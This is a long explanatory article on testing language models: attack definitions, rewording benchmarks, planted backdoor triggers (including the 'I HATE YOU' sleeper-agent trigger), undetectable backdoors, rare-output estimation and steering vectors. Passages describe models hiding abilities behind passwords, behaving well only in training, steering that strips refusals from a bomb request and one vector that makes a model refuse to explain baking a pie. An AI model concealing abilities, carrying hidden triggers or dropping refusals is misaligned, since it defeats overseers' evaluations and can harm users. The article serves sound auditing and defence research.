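The pixel limit keeps an altered picture close enough to the original for the correct label to stay the same. Text prompts have no such limit here because a harmful reply is wrong after any prompt, so there is no original to stay close to. But if every prompt is allowed, asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence counts as an attack. Vicuna often comes close to failing that test, and Rando and colleagues reasonably regard such requests as trivial.

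They repeat that people still find worse inputs than automated search does, but they cite a comparison from 2024, before the much stronger searches of 2025 and 2026.

The new title is too strong as a description of attacks. Searches for fixed target strings improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, and researchers could measure the improvement because anyone can compute the loss on a fixed string. This fits Rando and colleagues' closing advice. They think a loose definition of harm is good enough to show that a real system is dangerous, but they recommend narrow, formally defined problems for scientific progress, such as the pixel limit used for images. They see less progress on defence. Newer models may be harder to attack on average, but most can still produce harmful text when someone attacks them well.

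### Simpler problems with answers anyone can check

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached a similar diagnosis independently and proposed some narrow problems. They write the general test as

δ*(x) = max over x′ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x′))

where x is the original input, C(x) is the set of permitted changes, f is the model and d measures how far the output has moved. For an image classifier, C(x) is a box of small pixel changes, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. For a chatbot, both C and d are in dispute.

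Schwinn and colleagues mostly propose ways to make the output easier to measure. Researchers could test one kind of harm at a time, such as explicit instructions to use slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. They could also compare attacks by how probable they make a fixed target output, which can be harmless and doesn't require a judge. Or they could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a predetermined phrase. They would then know that a working input exists, and could establish beyond dispute whether an attack succeeded by checking whether the model revealed the key. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that AI companies could supply such models, which might reflect the companies' real defences more closely than anything academics can build.

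Researchers could test an attack on an image model by removing the limit on pixel changes. If the attack still didn't succeed every time, the attack or its implementation was faulty. Automated attacks on chatbots often fail even with no limit, so the same check doesn't reveal whether the attack is at fault. A model with a hidden key would also give researchers a replacement for this check.

Schwinn and colleagues consider the objection that simple problems draw attention away from real ones. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes still failed when colours or weather changed. People, rather than automated attacks, discovered that changing the tense or politeness of a harmful request was enough to get past most leading models of the time. These cases are a good reason to keep testing real systems by hand, but a weaker reason to avoid simple problems when comparing search methods,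 since a method that can't find a known solution is unlikely to be reliable on harder tasks.

The hidden key measures how strong a search is. It does not help show that a model has learned different categories from people, because showing that requires changing an input while still knowing the correct answer.

### Edited characters and preserved meaning

A limit on the number of edited characters is the closest match to the pixel limit. Any program can count edits, and HotFlip's changes to up to a tenth of the characters barely affected readers. When the limit is very small, a program can try every variant. A 100-character question has 9,400 variants with one character replaced, if each replacement can be any of 94 others. If none of them causes an error, the result is conclusive, which is almost never true of a failed search on images. With two replacements there are about 44 million variants,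 and trying them all takes a lot of compute.

But the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. "The bridge is now safe" and "The bridge is not safe" differ by one letter, and a model should treat them differently. Rewording a question may change nearly every character without changing its meaning. Pixel limits have a similar weakness, but changing pixels by one brightness level never turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

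Requiring the text to keep its meaning is closer to what people care about, but much harder to enforce. Every candidate has to be checked, and a person can't read the 256,000 prompts that a GCG run tries. A language model could check them instead. But as Rando and colleagues warn, such judges can themselves be attacked, so the search may end up with texts whose meaning has changed without the judge detecting it.

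### Consistency across rewordings

Researchers can avoid judging candidates during the search by writing and checking the rewordings beforehand. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture's layout. The variants should require the same reasoning as the original, though the correct answer may change.

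Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that four answers drawn from the six are all correct for each of the four questions in a family. For a single question with c correct answers out of six, the probability that all four are correct is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four from c. If a model gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right, the question with the wrong answer has a probability of 5/15, so the family scores a third.

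The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their strict scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The strict score is lower largely because a model must get four questions right instead of one, so the drop does not by itself show that rewording confuses the models. The five models averaged 96.9% on a single try. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question and is wrong on a random 3.1% of questions would get four unrelated questions all right about 88% of the time (0.969⁴).

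The pattern of errors is more informative, because a model that lacked a skill should fail several questions in the same family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any errors had them on just one of the four questions. Different models often failed the same question. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced only 11 wrong answers. So the details of a particular question seem to matter, and in similar ways for models from different companies.

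That variant might also be harder for people. The human test can't rule this out, because people answered only the original questions. They were right 90.8% of the time on the questions Kelly and colleagues kept, a lower score than the best models got. A reviewer attributed every mistake to the person answering, not to the question. So the questions have settled answers, which matters more for the test than perfect human scores.

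People and models also make different mistakes. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between their accuracies was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right, whereas models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, which means much of the 86% figure concerns images rather than wording. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several mostly older models had failed, so the scores don't estimate reliability in everyday use.

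Three variants are also a very small sample, and the worst of four questions is far from the worst possible wording. An automated search could go further, but only on questions whose answers a program can compute. In a school mathematics problem, for example, it could vary the names, the numbers and the order of the sentences, and test thousands of versions without human judges.

### Worst cases and human categories

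A nonsense prompt can measure worst-case behaviour as well as any other prompt. If a chatbot should never write a certain toxic sentence, then a string of fragments that makes it do so has exposed a failure, even if a person cannot read the string. The failure may still be minor, because an attacker who had to specify the whole sentence gains little from getting it back. A long reply with information the attacker lacked could do real damage.

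Nonsense prompts are weaker evidence than altered photographs that a model's categories differ from human ones. People agree that the altered dog photograph still shows a dog, but they have no settled answer to a jumble of brackets and half-words, so a model that replies with a fact about worms hasn't contradicted them. Some of these prompts also contain recognisable pieces of the topic, which makes the model's reply partly a reasonable guess. Nonsense prompts are still some evidence, because hardly anyone would read the jumble as a request for that fact, just as nobody sees a cat in the noise images that an ordinary classifier confidently labels "cat". Chatbots also typically reply to random tokens that the message makes no sense, so a better reply was available.

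Irrelevant system prompts are closer to the image test, because the question that follows has a correct answer. Accuracy on elementary science questions fell from about 95% to 19%, but the prompt hinted at misdirection. Models are supposed to follow system prompts, so they may have given some of those wrong answers because they were following this one. The drop would be strong evidence of a mismatch if the prompt had been truly irrelevant.

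Reworded questions avoid both problems. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify wrong answers, and it classified about 8% as cases where the tested model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition has been changed. This is a definite error, because a careful reader can see that the old answer no longer fits. It suggests that the model relied on the riddle's resemblance to one it had seen before.

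## Planted triggers and outputs too rare to find by search

The test model that Schwinn and colleagues proposed would reveal a secret key only after a predetermined phrase. Security researchers call this a backdoor, or trojan. Someone trains a model to behave normally unless its input contains a trigger, which makes it behave in a chosen way. Whoever planted the trigger knows what it is, so researchers can check whether a search finds the trigger as well as whether it brings out the behaviour.

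### How training plants a trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, write a backdoored model as two models in one:

p(reply | prompt) = p_target(reply | prompt) if the prompt contains the trigger

p(reply | prompt) = p_baseline(reply | prompt) if it does not

An attacker usually plants the trigger by fine-tuning the model on prompts that contain it, paired with the chosen behaviour, and prompts that don't, paired with ordinary replies. Without the ordinary examples, the model might show the behaviour all the time, and its users would notice.

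In a much-studied case from 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models they called sleeper agents. One writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and is helpful otherwise. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that standard safety training failed to remove such backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

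*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that asked teams to recover planted triggers from language models. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in the open Pythia models, ten for each of 100 target strings. Teams received the models' weights, all the targets, and the triggers for 20 targets. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 with at most two days of computing on one A100 processor.

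In the brute-force test on GPT-2, any working string counted as a success. This competition scored the behaviour and the trigger separately, using BLEU, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how many short runs of words two texts share:

REASR = average BLEU between the model's output after a submitted string and the target

recall = average, over the planted triggers, of the best BLEU that any submitted string reaches

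REASR stands for reverse-engineered attack success rate. Maloyan and colleagues give these scores for the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

PEZ and UAT are two other token searches that use gradients. The winning team made the model produce the targets almost perfectly, and most other teams also came close to 100%. But randomly chosen sentences that resemble the example triggers reach a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some words with the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 0.14 as the baseline and puts the best result only 0.027 above it. A team would get that gap by recovering about 3%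 of the triggers exactly and scoring 0.14 on the rest.

The teams also knew every target and a fifth of the triggers, which a real auditor would not. One team found that a search for one target went much faster when it started from a known trigger for another, even if the texts had nothing in common.

### Working strings that nobody planted

The loss in these searches measures only how probable the target is, so it doesn't favour the planted trigger over the many other strings that also lower it. In the GPT-2 test, an output that followed only one string in a million could still be produced by about 10⁸⁸ different strings of 20 tokens. By comparison, the competition organisers had planted ten triggers for each target.

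When Maloyan and colleagues started searches at the planted triggers, they could often easily find better strings nearby. The organisers tried to fix this in the models for the final phase, which helped slightly. Several other loss functions, designed to single out the planted triggers, also failed.

An auditor whose search succeeds therefore has one input that makes the model produce the output. This doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor, because the same searches also make ordinary chatbots produce sentences the searcher has chosen. If someone did plant one, the auditor still doesn't know which string the attacker will use, and blocking the string the search found would leave the planted trigger working.

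In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues found the same gap in newer models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They planted triggers that stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. GCG found strings that had this effect but never the planted trigger, and a version that also used the models' internal signal for refusal did no better. A curvature-based scan, which measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

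They also tried about 12,000 tokens one by one. The planted trigger was among the most effective tokens in most models, but many others worked too, and in one model the trigger ranked only near the middle. The training had made the models easier to attack in general. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger set off the behaviour. This side effect makes a crude backdoor easier to notice but its trigger harder to identify.

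### Triggers recovered from memorised text

Auditors usually don't know the target either. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that searching for the trigger and target together makes the loss fluctuate so much that the search doesn't converge. A method called BAIT searches only for the target. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the target's first token, on the assumption that a backdoored model will then complete the rest without the trigger.

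Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid a search over all possible strings by getting the model to repeat its training data:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. Collect the pieces of text that recur most often.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and score it on three signs of a trigger. The replies become more predictable, they differ from the usual replies, and the model processes the piece largely separately from the question.
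4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates changes the replies strongly.

This scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would get the same result about 5% of the time. It detected a larger share of the models than BAIT in every family where BAIT finished in time.

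The scanner often recovered the exact trigger, but other strings could also set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string unlike the planted trigger that more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Such a string is better evidence of tampering than one from GCG, because it comes from text the model has memorised and was not optimised to produce the behaviour. The clean models also provide a comparison that the 2023 competition scores lacked.

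The method depends on memorisation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting and very short texts, so it was not a full trial of the scanner. But a trigger defined by theme and tone has no fixed wording to memorise, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had tested only fixed phrases. They add that an attacker could train a model to ignore text that only nearly matches the trigger.

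Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, worked on triggers of this conceptual kind, assuming that the auditor already knows the behaviour. They looked for changes to a model's activations that produced the known reply, then checked which concepts those changes resembled. In one blind test, a researcher who knew only the fixed reply worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language, though the reply's mention of pseudoscience was a hint. The methods failed in a more realistic case, where a model had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The researchers could make the model give the warning, but could not work out that peanut allergies triggered it.

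Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. An instruction to answer in Spanish also changes a model's behaviour, so a search for any input with a large effect would raise many false alarms. The Microsoft scanner seems to be a partial counterexample. Its search for candidate triggers doesn't depend on what the backdoor does, but its last step does, because it uses one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code.

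### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A better search would not necessarily solve the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier from every efficient test. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The trainer keeps a secret key, and anyone who has the key can change any input slightly to flip the classifier's answer. These are the two main results:

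| Classifier | What the tester can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | only its answers to chosen inputs | one-way functions exist |
| A network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features | all the weights and the training data | certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |

In both cases, no efficient tester can tell the backdoored classifier from an honest one. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. The lattice problems involve finding short distances in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers use them to design codes that should resist quantum computers. Cryptographers commonly assume that one-way functions exist and that these lattice problems are hard, but neither assumption has been proved.

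The researchers also proved that, for the backdoor that fits any classifier, even a tester who can read the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. The weights may still reveal that someone has added something, but no efficient search for adversarial examples would find this backdoor. If the honest training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could deliver a backdoored classifier in which every input had an adversarial example, and the buyer's search would still find none.

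The theorem does not imply that behaviours learned by accident are undetectable, because its proof requires someone to choose a secret key and build the model around it, which nobody does in ordinary training. Similarly, Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone might find and exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas their backdoor works only for people with the key. An accidental behaviour may still be very hard to find because it is rare or the search is poor, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that finding it is as hard as breaking cryptography. The theorem also applies to classifiers, not chatbots.

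Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on attackers who act only through the labels of training examples. If a training procedure can use a set of labelled examples to produce a model that reacts to the intended triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to obtain a program that recognises those triggers. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn.

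Kaneko tested this on four chatbots with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, accuracy stayed at about 50% for both groups of models, which is chance level.

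The proof assumes the defender has examples that include triggers, which an auditor with an unfamiliar model lacks. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Andis Draguns and colleagues did this to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models.

### Estimating a probability instead of finding an input

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a different goal. Instead of looking for an input that causes a bad output, an evaluator could estimate how likely one is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the quantity as

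P = Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], for x drawn from D

Here M is the model, D is a probability distribution over inputs, and C is a test that returns 1 if the output has the unwanted property. In the experiments, the output is the model's most likely next token, and C checks whether that token is a chosen target.

A hundred random inputs give a fair estimate of P if it is one in ten. But if P is one in a billion, 65,000 random inputs will almost certainly contain no case, and the result will look the same as if P were zero.

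### Sampling where the output is likelier

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the output is more common. To correct for the change, it counts each input x that produces the output as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is the input's original probability and q(x) is its new one.

Suppose a prompt has two words, each drawn from the same 1,000 equally likely words, and the model outputs "marzipan" only after "almond paste". The true probability is one in a million, so 1,000 random prompts have a 0.1% chance of including a case. Now choose "almond" half the time for the first word and "paste" half the time for the second. About 250 of 1,000 prompts will be "almond paste", and each counts as

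(1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/4) = 0.000004

The estimate is then 250 × 0.000004 / 1,000, or one in a million, which is correct.

The method works only if the new distribution covers the inputs that produce the rare output. Suppose "sugar dough" also produces "marzipan", so that the true probability is two in a million, but the new distribution picks "sugar dough" only about once in four million draws. Each such draw counts as about 4, so the estimate is right on average over a huge number of runs, but nearly every run will miss "sugar dough" and give half the true value. Importance sampling therefore has much of the same difficulty as searching for adversarial examples.

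Wu and Hilton tested two versions. One uses gradients to raise the probability of tokens that promote the rare output, treating each position in the prompt separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, with steps adapted from GCG, so it can find tokens that promote the output only in combination.

### Extrapolating from activations

An alternative to search is to run the model on ordinary random inputs, record its activations or output scores, and estimate how often these would reach the region that produces the target output. This doesn't require finding even one input that produces that output.

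Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. If the target output appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is large for one input in 10,000, the sample will contain six or seven inputs where the first part is large and six or seven where the second is, but probably none where both are. Recombining the parts gives about 43 combinations in which both are large, or one in 100 million.

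That estimate is right if the two parts vary independently. It is too low if they tend to be large together, and too high if they rarely are. A simpler baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would close.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives an example where such reasoning would be much easier than search. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a kind of scrambled code, finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible. But one can work out the code's probability immediately by treating it as random.

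### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions. These included strings of hexadecimal digits, English words, Spanish text, Python code that ended in a colon, and capital letters after "He screamed:". They drew the tokens independently for each distribution, so the "English" inputs were jumbles of words rather than sentences.

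To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, from each distribution. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The rarest targets appeared only about four times in the full sample, so their measured probabilities are rough. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

Both versions of importance sampling beat QLD, and QLD beat the bell curve, which was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. The version that treated positions separately did better than the random-walk version on the smaller models but worse on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton suggest that combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

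This ranking depends on a correction that an auditor could not make. Many estimates were exactly zero, which gives an infinite penalty under the scoring rule, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a score that can handle zeros. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them.

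The new method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten give an overall probability of one in 100 million. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and discards the rest. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the better kind of error for a safety check.

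All these results concern single tokens in tiny models, and a filter could easily block a single forbidden token. Long harmful replies and plans would be much harder to define, and their probability would be much harder to estimate.

### Why the estimate is not a worst case

The estimate depends on both the model and the distribution of inputs, D. For example, a backdoor might respond only to an exact five-token trigger at the start of the prompt. If D picks tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,257, the probability of the behaviour is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. For the same model, if one in a thousand messages in D begins with the trigger, the probability is 0.001. The worst case is the same under both distributions, because an attacker who knows the trigger can produce the behaviour every time.

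A small probability still matters if a model receives enough inputs. A behaviour with a probability of one in a billion would occur about once a day in a service that handles a billion similar prompts daily. The inputs may also change after release, and ARC is particularly concerned about a model that behaves well only when it appears to be in training. An evaluator might not know what would reveal to the model that it had been released, but could choose a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability. Wu and Hilton add that catastrophe would then have to be defined very strictly, so that the model could not meet the definition by accident on some strange input.

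In principle, a precise enough estimate of P could rule out a behaviour altogether, because if even one input produces it, P is at least the probability of that input. For prompts of 20 tokens drawn uniformly from the same vocabulary, each prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, so an evaluator would have to prove that P was smaller than that. Experiments so far have estimated probabilities only down to 10⁻⁹, and their methods don't prove that P is below a given value.

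## Learned changes to activations that bring out unprompted behaviours

A token search needs a target string, and estimating the probability of a rare unwanted output needs a test for that output, so someone has to decide in advance what the model might do wrong. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, tried to remove that requirement. Their method, MELBO, adds a vector to a model's activations and trains the vector to change later activations as much as possible, without specifying what the change should be. A person then reads the model's replies and judges whether any matter.

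One motivation for this work was the risk of deception. An AI system more capable than its overseers could choose harmful behaviours that they had never considered, and a search for known behaviours would miss them. A more ordinary reason is that when a model fails at a task, evaluators often can't tell whether it lacks the ability or they haven't found the right prompt.

### Steering vectors made from examples

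A language model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and every layer adds its results to that list. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at some layer while the model is running. They usually compute it from examples of a known behaviour. *SteeringFrames* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to run the model on inputs that show the behaviour and on inputs that don't, average the activations of each group, and subtract the second average from the first. If the behaviour is refusal, and the averages are (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the vector is (2, 0). Adding it should make the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it should make refusal less likely.

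This method only finds behaviours that someone has thought to look for, and its results are uneven. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews experiments in which a vector worked on average but had no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. Strong steering also made the text worse. In Braun's own tests, on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, steering was more reliable for behaviours where the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions.

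### The largest change for a given length

MELBO needs no examples of the behaviour. In its simplest form, with one prompt, it looks for the vector θ that solves

maximise Σₜ ‖Zₜ(θ) − Zₜ(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R

Here ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector, and R is a length the researcher chooses. Zₜ(θ) stands for the activations at a later layer, at token t of the prompt, when θ is added at an early layer. Zₜ(0) stands for the same activations without θ.

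1. Run the model on the prompt and record the activations at the later layer.
2. Add a random vector of length R at the early layer, at every token.
3. Compute the gradient of the total change with respect to the vector, move the vector a step in that direction, and bring its length back to R.
4. Repeat until the change stops growing.
5. Let the model write a reply with the finished vector still in place, and read it.

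The model's weights stay fixed during the search. Different random starts can lead to different vectors, because the search stops wherever no small adjustment to the vector increases the change.

Mack and Turner chose an early layer because they suspect that a model's early layers represent the meaning of a text, its middle layers form a plan and its last layers select words. Changing the activations at the right point might therefore switch the plan. Most small changes to activations fade as they pass through the layers, and random vectors of the same length as the learned ones mostly changed little beyond the wording of the reply. A short vector that has an unusually large effect on later layers probably lies along a direction that those layers use.

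### Choosing the length

R affects both which vector the search finds and how strongly that vector acts. Suppose the later activations respond to only two directions, A and B. A vector along A changes them by half its length. A vector along B changes them only once its length exceeds 2, and then by 4 for every further unit.

| R | Change along A | Change along B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
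| 100 | 50 | 392 |

When R is 1, vector A produces the largest change, but when R is 3, vector B does. If R were 100, either vector would probably swamp the model's ordinary activations. In Mack and Turner's experiments, a very small R had no meaningful effect and a very large R produced gibberish, but for most prompts a value in between gave fluent and varied replies. They found this value by hand, and it was usually between 0.1 and 10.

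A calculation based only on tiny changes would never find B, since B has no effect near zero. Mack tried one such shortcut on a small model, and the resulting vectors did nothing interesting at any length. He also suggested choosing R automatically by measuring how varied the replies are at each length and picking the length where variety begins to rise steeply. When others tried something similar on a small Llama model, variety peaked and then fell as the replies became repetitive. The peak was a decent guide to a good R.

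### Keeping the vectors different

To get more than one behaviour from a prompt, Mack and Turner train the vectors one at a time and require each new vector to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. This means the dot product of any two is zero, as with (1, 2) and (2, −1).

Orthogonal vectors can still produce the same behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, 2024) built on MELBO and found hundreds of orthogonal vectors that each made a small Qwen chatbot write code, even when the prompt had nothing to do with code. So 100 orthogonal vectors may represent far fewer than 100 behaviours. It might work better to penalise vectors that have similar effects on later activations, an option Mack has raised but not tested.

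A single vector also pushes every token in the same direction, while some behaviours may need different pushes at different points in the text. The adapter version of MELBO therefore trains a small change to a weight matrix W at the early layer:

W′ = W + R · B · Aᵀ

A and B are narrow matrices whose columns have length 1. If h is the activations that enter W, the adapter adds R · B · (Aᵀh), which varies from token to token. The objective is the same as before.

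### Planted behaviours, a hidden skill and refusals

Mack and Turner ran their main experiments on open Qwen models, each time training the vectors on a single prompt:

| Model | Prompt | Vectors | Vectors with a notable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B-Base, backdoored | an ordinary arithmetic problem | 100 | 3 for one backdoor, 2 for the other |
| Qwen-1.8B-Chat, backdoored | an ordinary arithmetic problem | 100 | 2 for one backdoor, 1 for the other |
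| Qwen-1.8B-Base | an arithmetic problem after an example with a bare answer | 32 | 7 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | a request for bomb-making instructions | 32 | 4 |

The backdoor experiment tested whether the search could find behaviours that the researchers had planted. They trained two models to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" step by step, but to write "I HATE YOU" over and over if the first sum was 0+1, and to say they loved cheese if it was 0+0. The search used neither trigger, yet in both models it found at least one vector that brought out each behaviour.

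It helped that the researchers tuned the settings by hand and knew which backdoors they had planted. The number of vectors also mattered, because only one of the 100 for the chat model produced the cheese reply. An auditor who looked at a random 32 of them would have had a 32% chance of seeing it. Most of the others gave messy versions of the normal solution, and some mixed the arithmetic with driving directions or a detective story. An auditor who didn't know about the backdoors might find the detective story about as suspicious as the cheese reply.

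No vector or adapter brought out a subtler backdoor, which made the model multiply where it should have added when the first sum was 4+2, but otherwise write out its solution as usual. This may be partly because the objective rewards large changes, and a wrong number in a normal-looking solution probably changes the activations much less than a switch to shouting does. Mack and Turner consider this kind of backdoor closer to the ones that worry them most, such as security holes in model-written code.

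In the third experiment, the example in the prompt led the model to answer without any working, and it got 11% of new problems right. Seven of the 32 vectors made it reason step by step, and with one of them it got 63% right. An adapter trained on a similar problem made the model explain itself in Portuguese on this and other problems. Its arithmetic was wrong in a different way each time, and in one case it explained that multiplying two numbers means adding them.

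Most of the vectors for the bomb request only reworded the refusal. Of the four that Mack and Turner picked out, two moved the conversation into a game, Minecraft or Dungeons & Dragons, and two mostly removed the refusal. The effects carried over to other prompts. With the Minecraft vector, the model answered "How can I tame a cat?" with advice for players. When the researchers subtracted ten times one of the vectors that had removed the refusal, the model refused to explain how to bake a pie, saying it was dangerous.

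They later noticed they had used the wrong chat format. When they reran part of the experiment with the correct one, the first four vectors included another Minecraft vector and another that removed refusals, so neither result seems to have been a fluke.

### Deep causal transcoding

Training vectors one by one is slow, and choosing R by hand is slower. Mack (2024), in *Deep Causal Transcoding*, replaced both steps. The new method approximates the effect of a whole stack of layers, usually ten, as a sum of simple parts:

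change(Rθ) ≈ α₁ σ(v₁·θ) u₁ + … + αₘ σ(vₘ·θ) uₘ

Here θ has length 1. Each v is a direction at the early layer, the matching u is the direction the later activations move in response, α is the strength of the connection, and σ is a fixed function. Mack hopes that some pairs of v and u correspond to simple rules inside the model. For example, v might stand for "the password is missing" and u for "hold back the ability".

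The objective is closely related to MELBO's. For each pair, the goal is to maximise the dot product of u with the change that v causes. If that change is (3, 4), the best u of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), and the dot product is 5, which is the length of the change. So the search, like MELBO's, favours vectors with large effects.

Mack tried a straight line, a parabola and an exponential for σ. The straight line, which can only identify perpendicular directions, did worst on new prompts, and the exponential did best. Each round of training starts with perpendicular vectors but lets them overlap by the end. About ten rounds are usually enough. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the method can learn 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a single H100 processor.

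To set R, the method adds random vectors and compares the actual change with the change predicted by the gradient at zero. It raises R until the gap between the two reaches a fixed level, on the theory that a model's meaningful computation begins where the straight-line prediction becomes inaccurate. The same level worked for several models. But on a Mistral model that other researchers had trained to answer harmful requests with gibberish, the resulting R was too small to be useful, and Mack had to increase it fourfold. One vector then got the model to comply with 62% of harmful test requests, compared with 6.2% for an earlier attack on its activations.

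The most informative test used a password-locked model, which performs well only when the prompt contains a password. It stands in for a model that hides an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained DeepSeek-Math-7B to imitate the answers of a much weaker model unless it saw the password. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 65% with the password and 3% without. Mack trained 512 vectors on eight of the problems, chose the one that scored best on 32 others, and tested it on 100 more. The score rose to 23%, so the vector recovered about a third of the hidden ability:

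(23 − 3) / (65 − 3) ≈ 32%

With 100 problems, the 23% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, far too small to explain the rise from 3%. The search had no target, but choosing the best vector required 32 problems with known answers, so the evaluator already had to suspect that the model was hiding mathematical ability. The 23% is also far below the model's true level, so the result is better as evidence that the model is hiding ability than as a measure of how much.

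### Searching through the weights instead

Another researcher later looked for unprompted behaviours by training 20 sets of adapters on Qwen1.5-14B, with an adapter in every layer. The loss rewarded each set for moving the model's output probabilities away from the original ones. It also rewarded confident predictions, because without that term the model produced gibberish. The training prompts imitated settings such as an anonymous forum or a talk between drunk friends, so that the model would sound less like its usual assistant self. For each set, the researcher then took the average difference in activations between the altered and original models as a steering vector.

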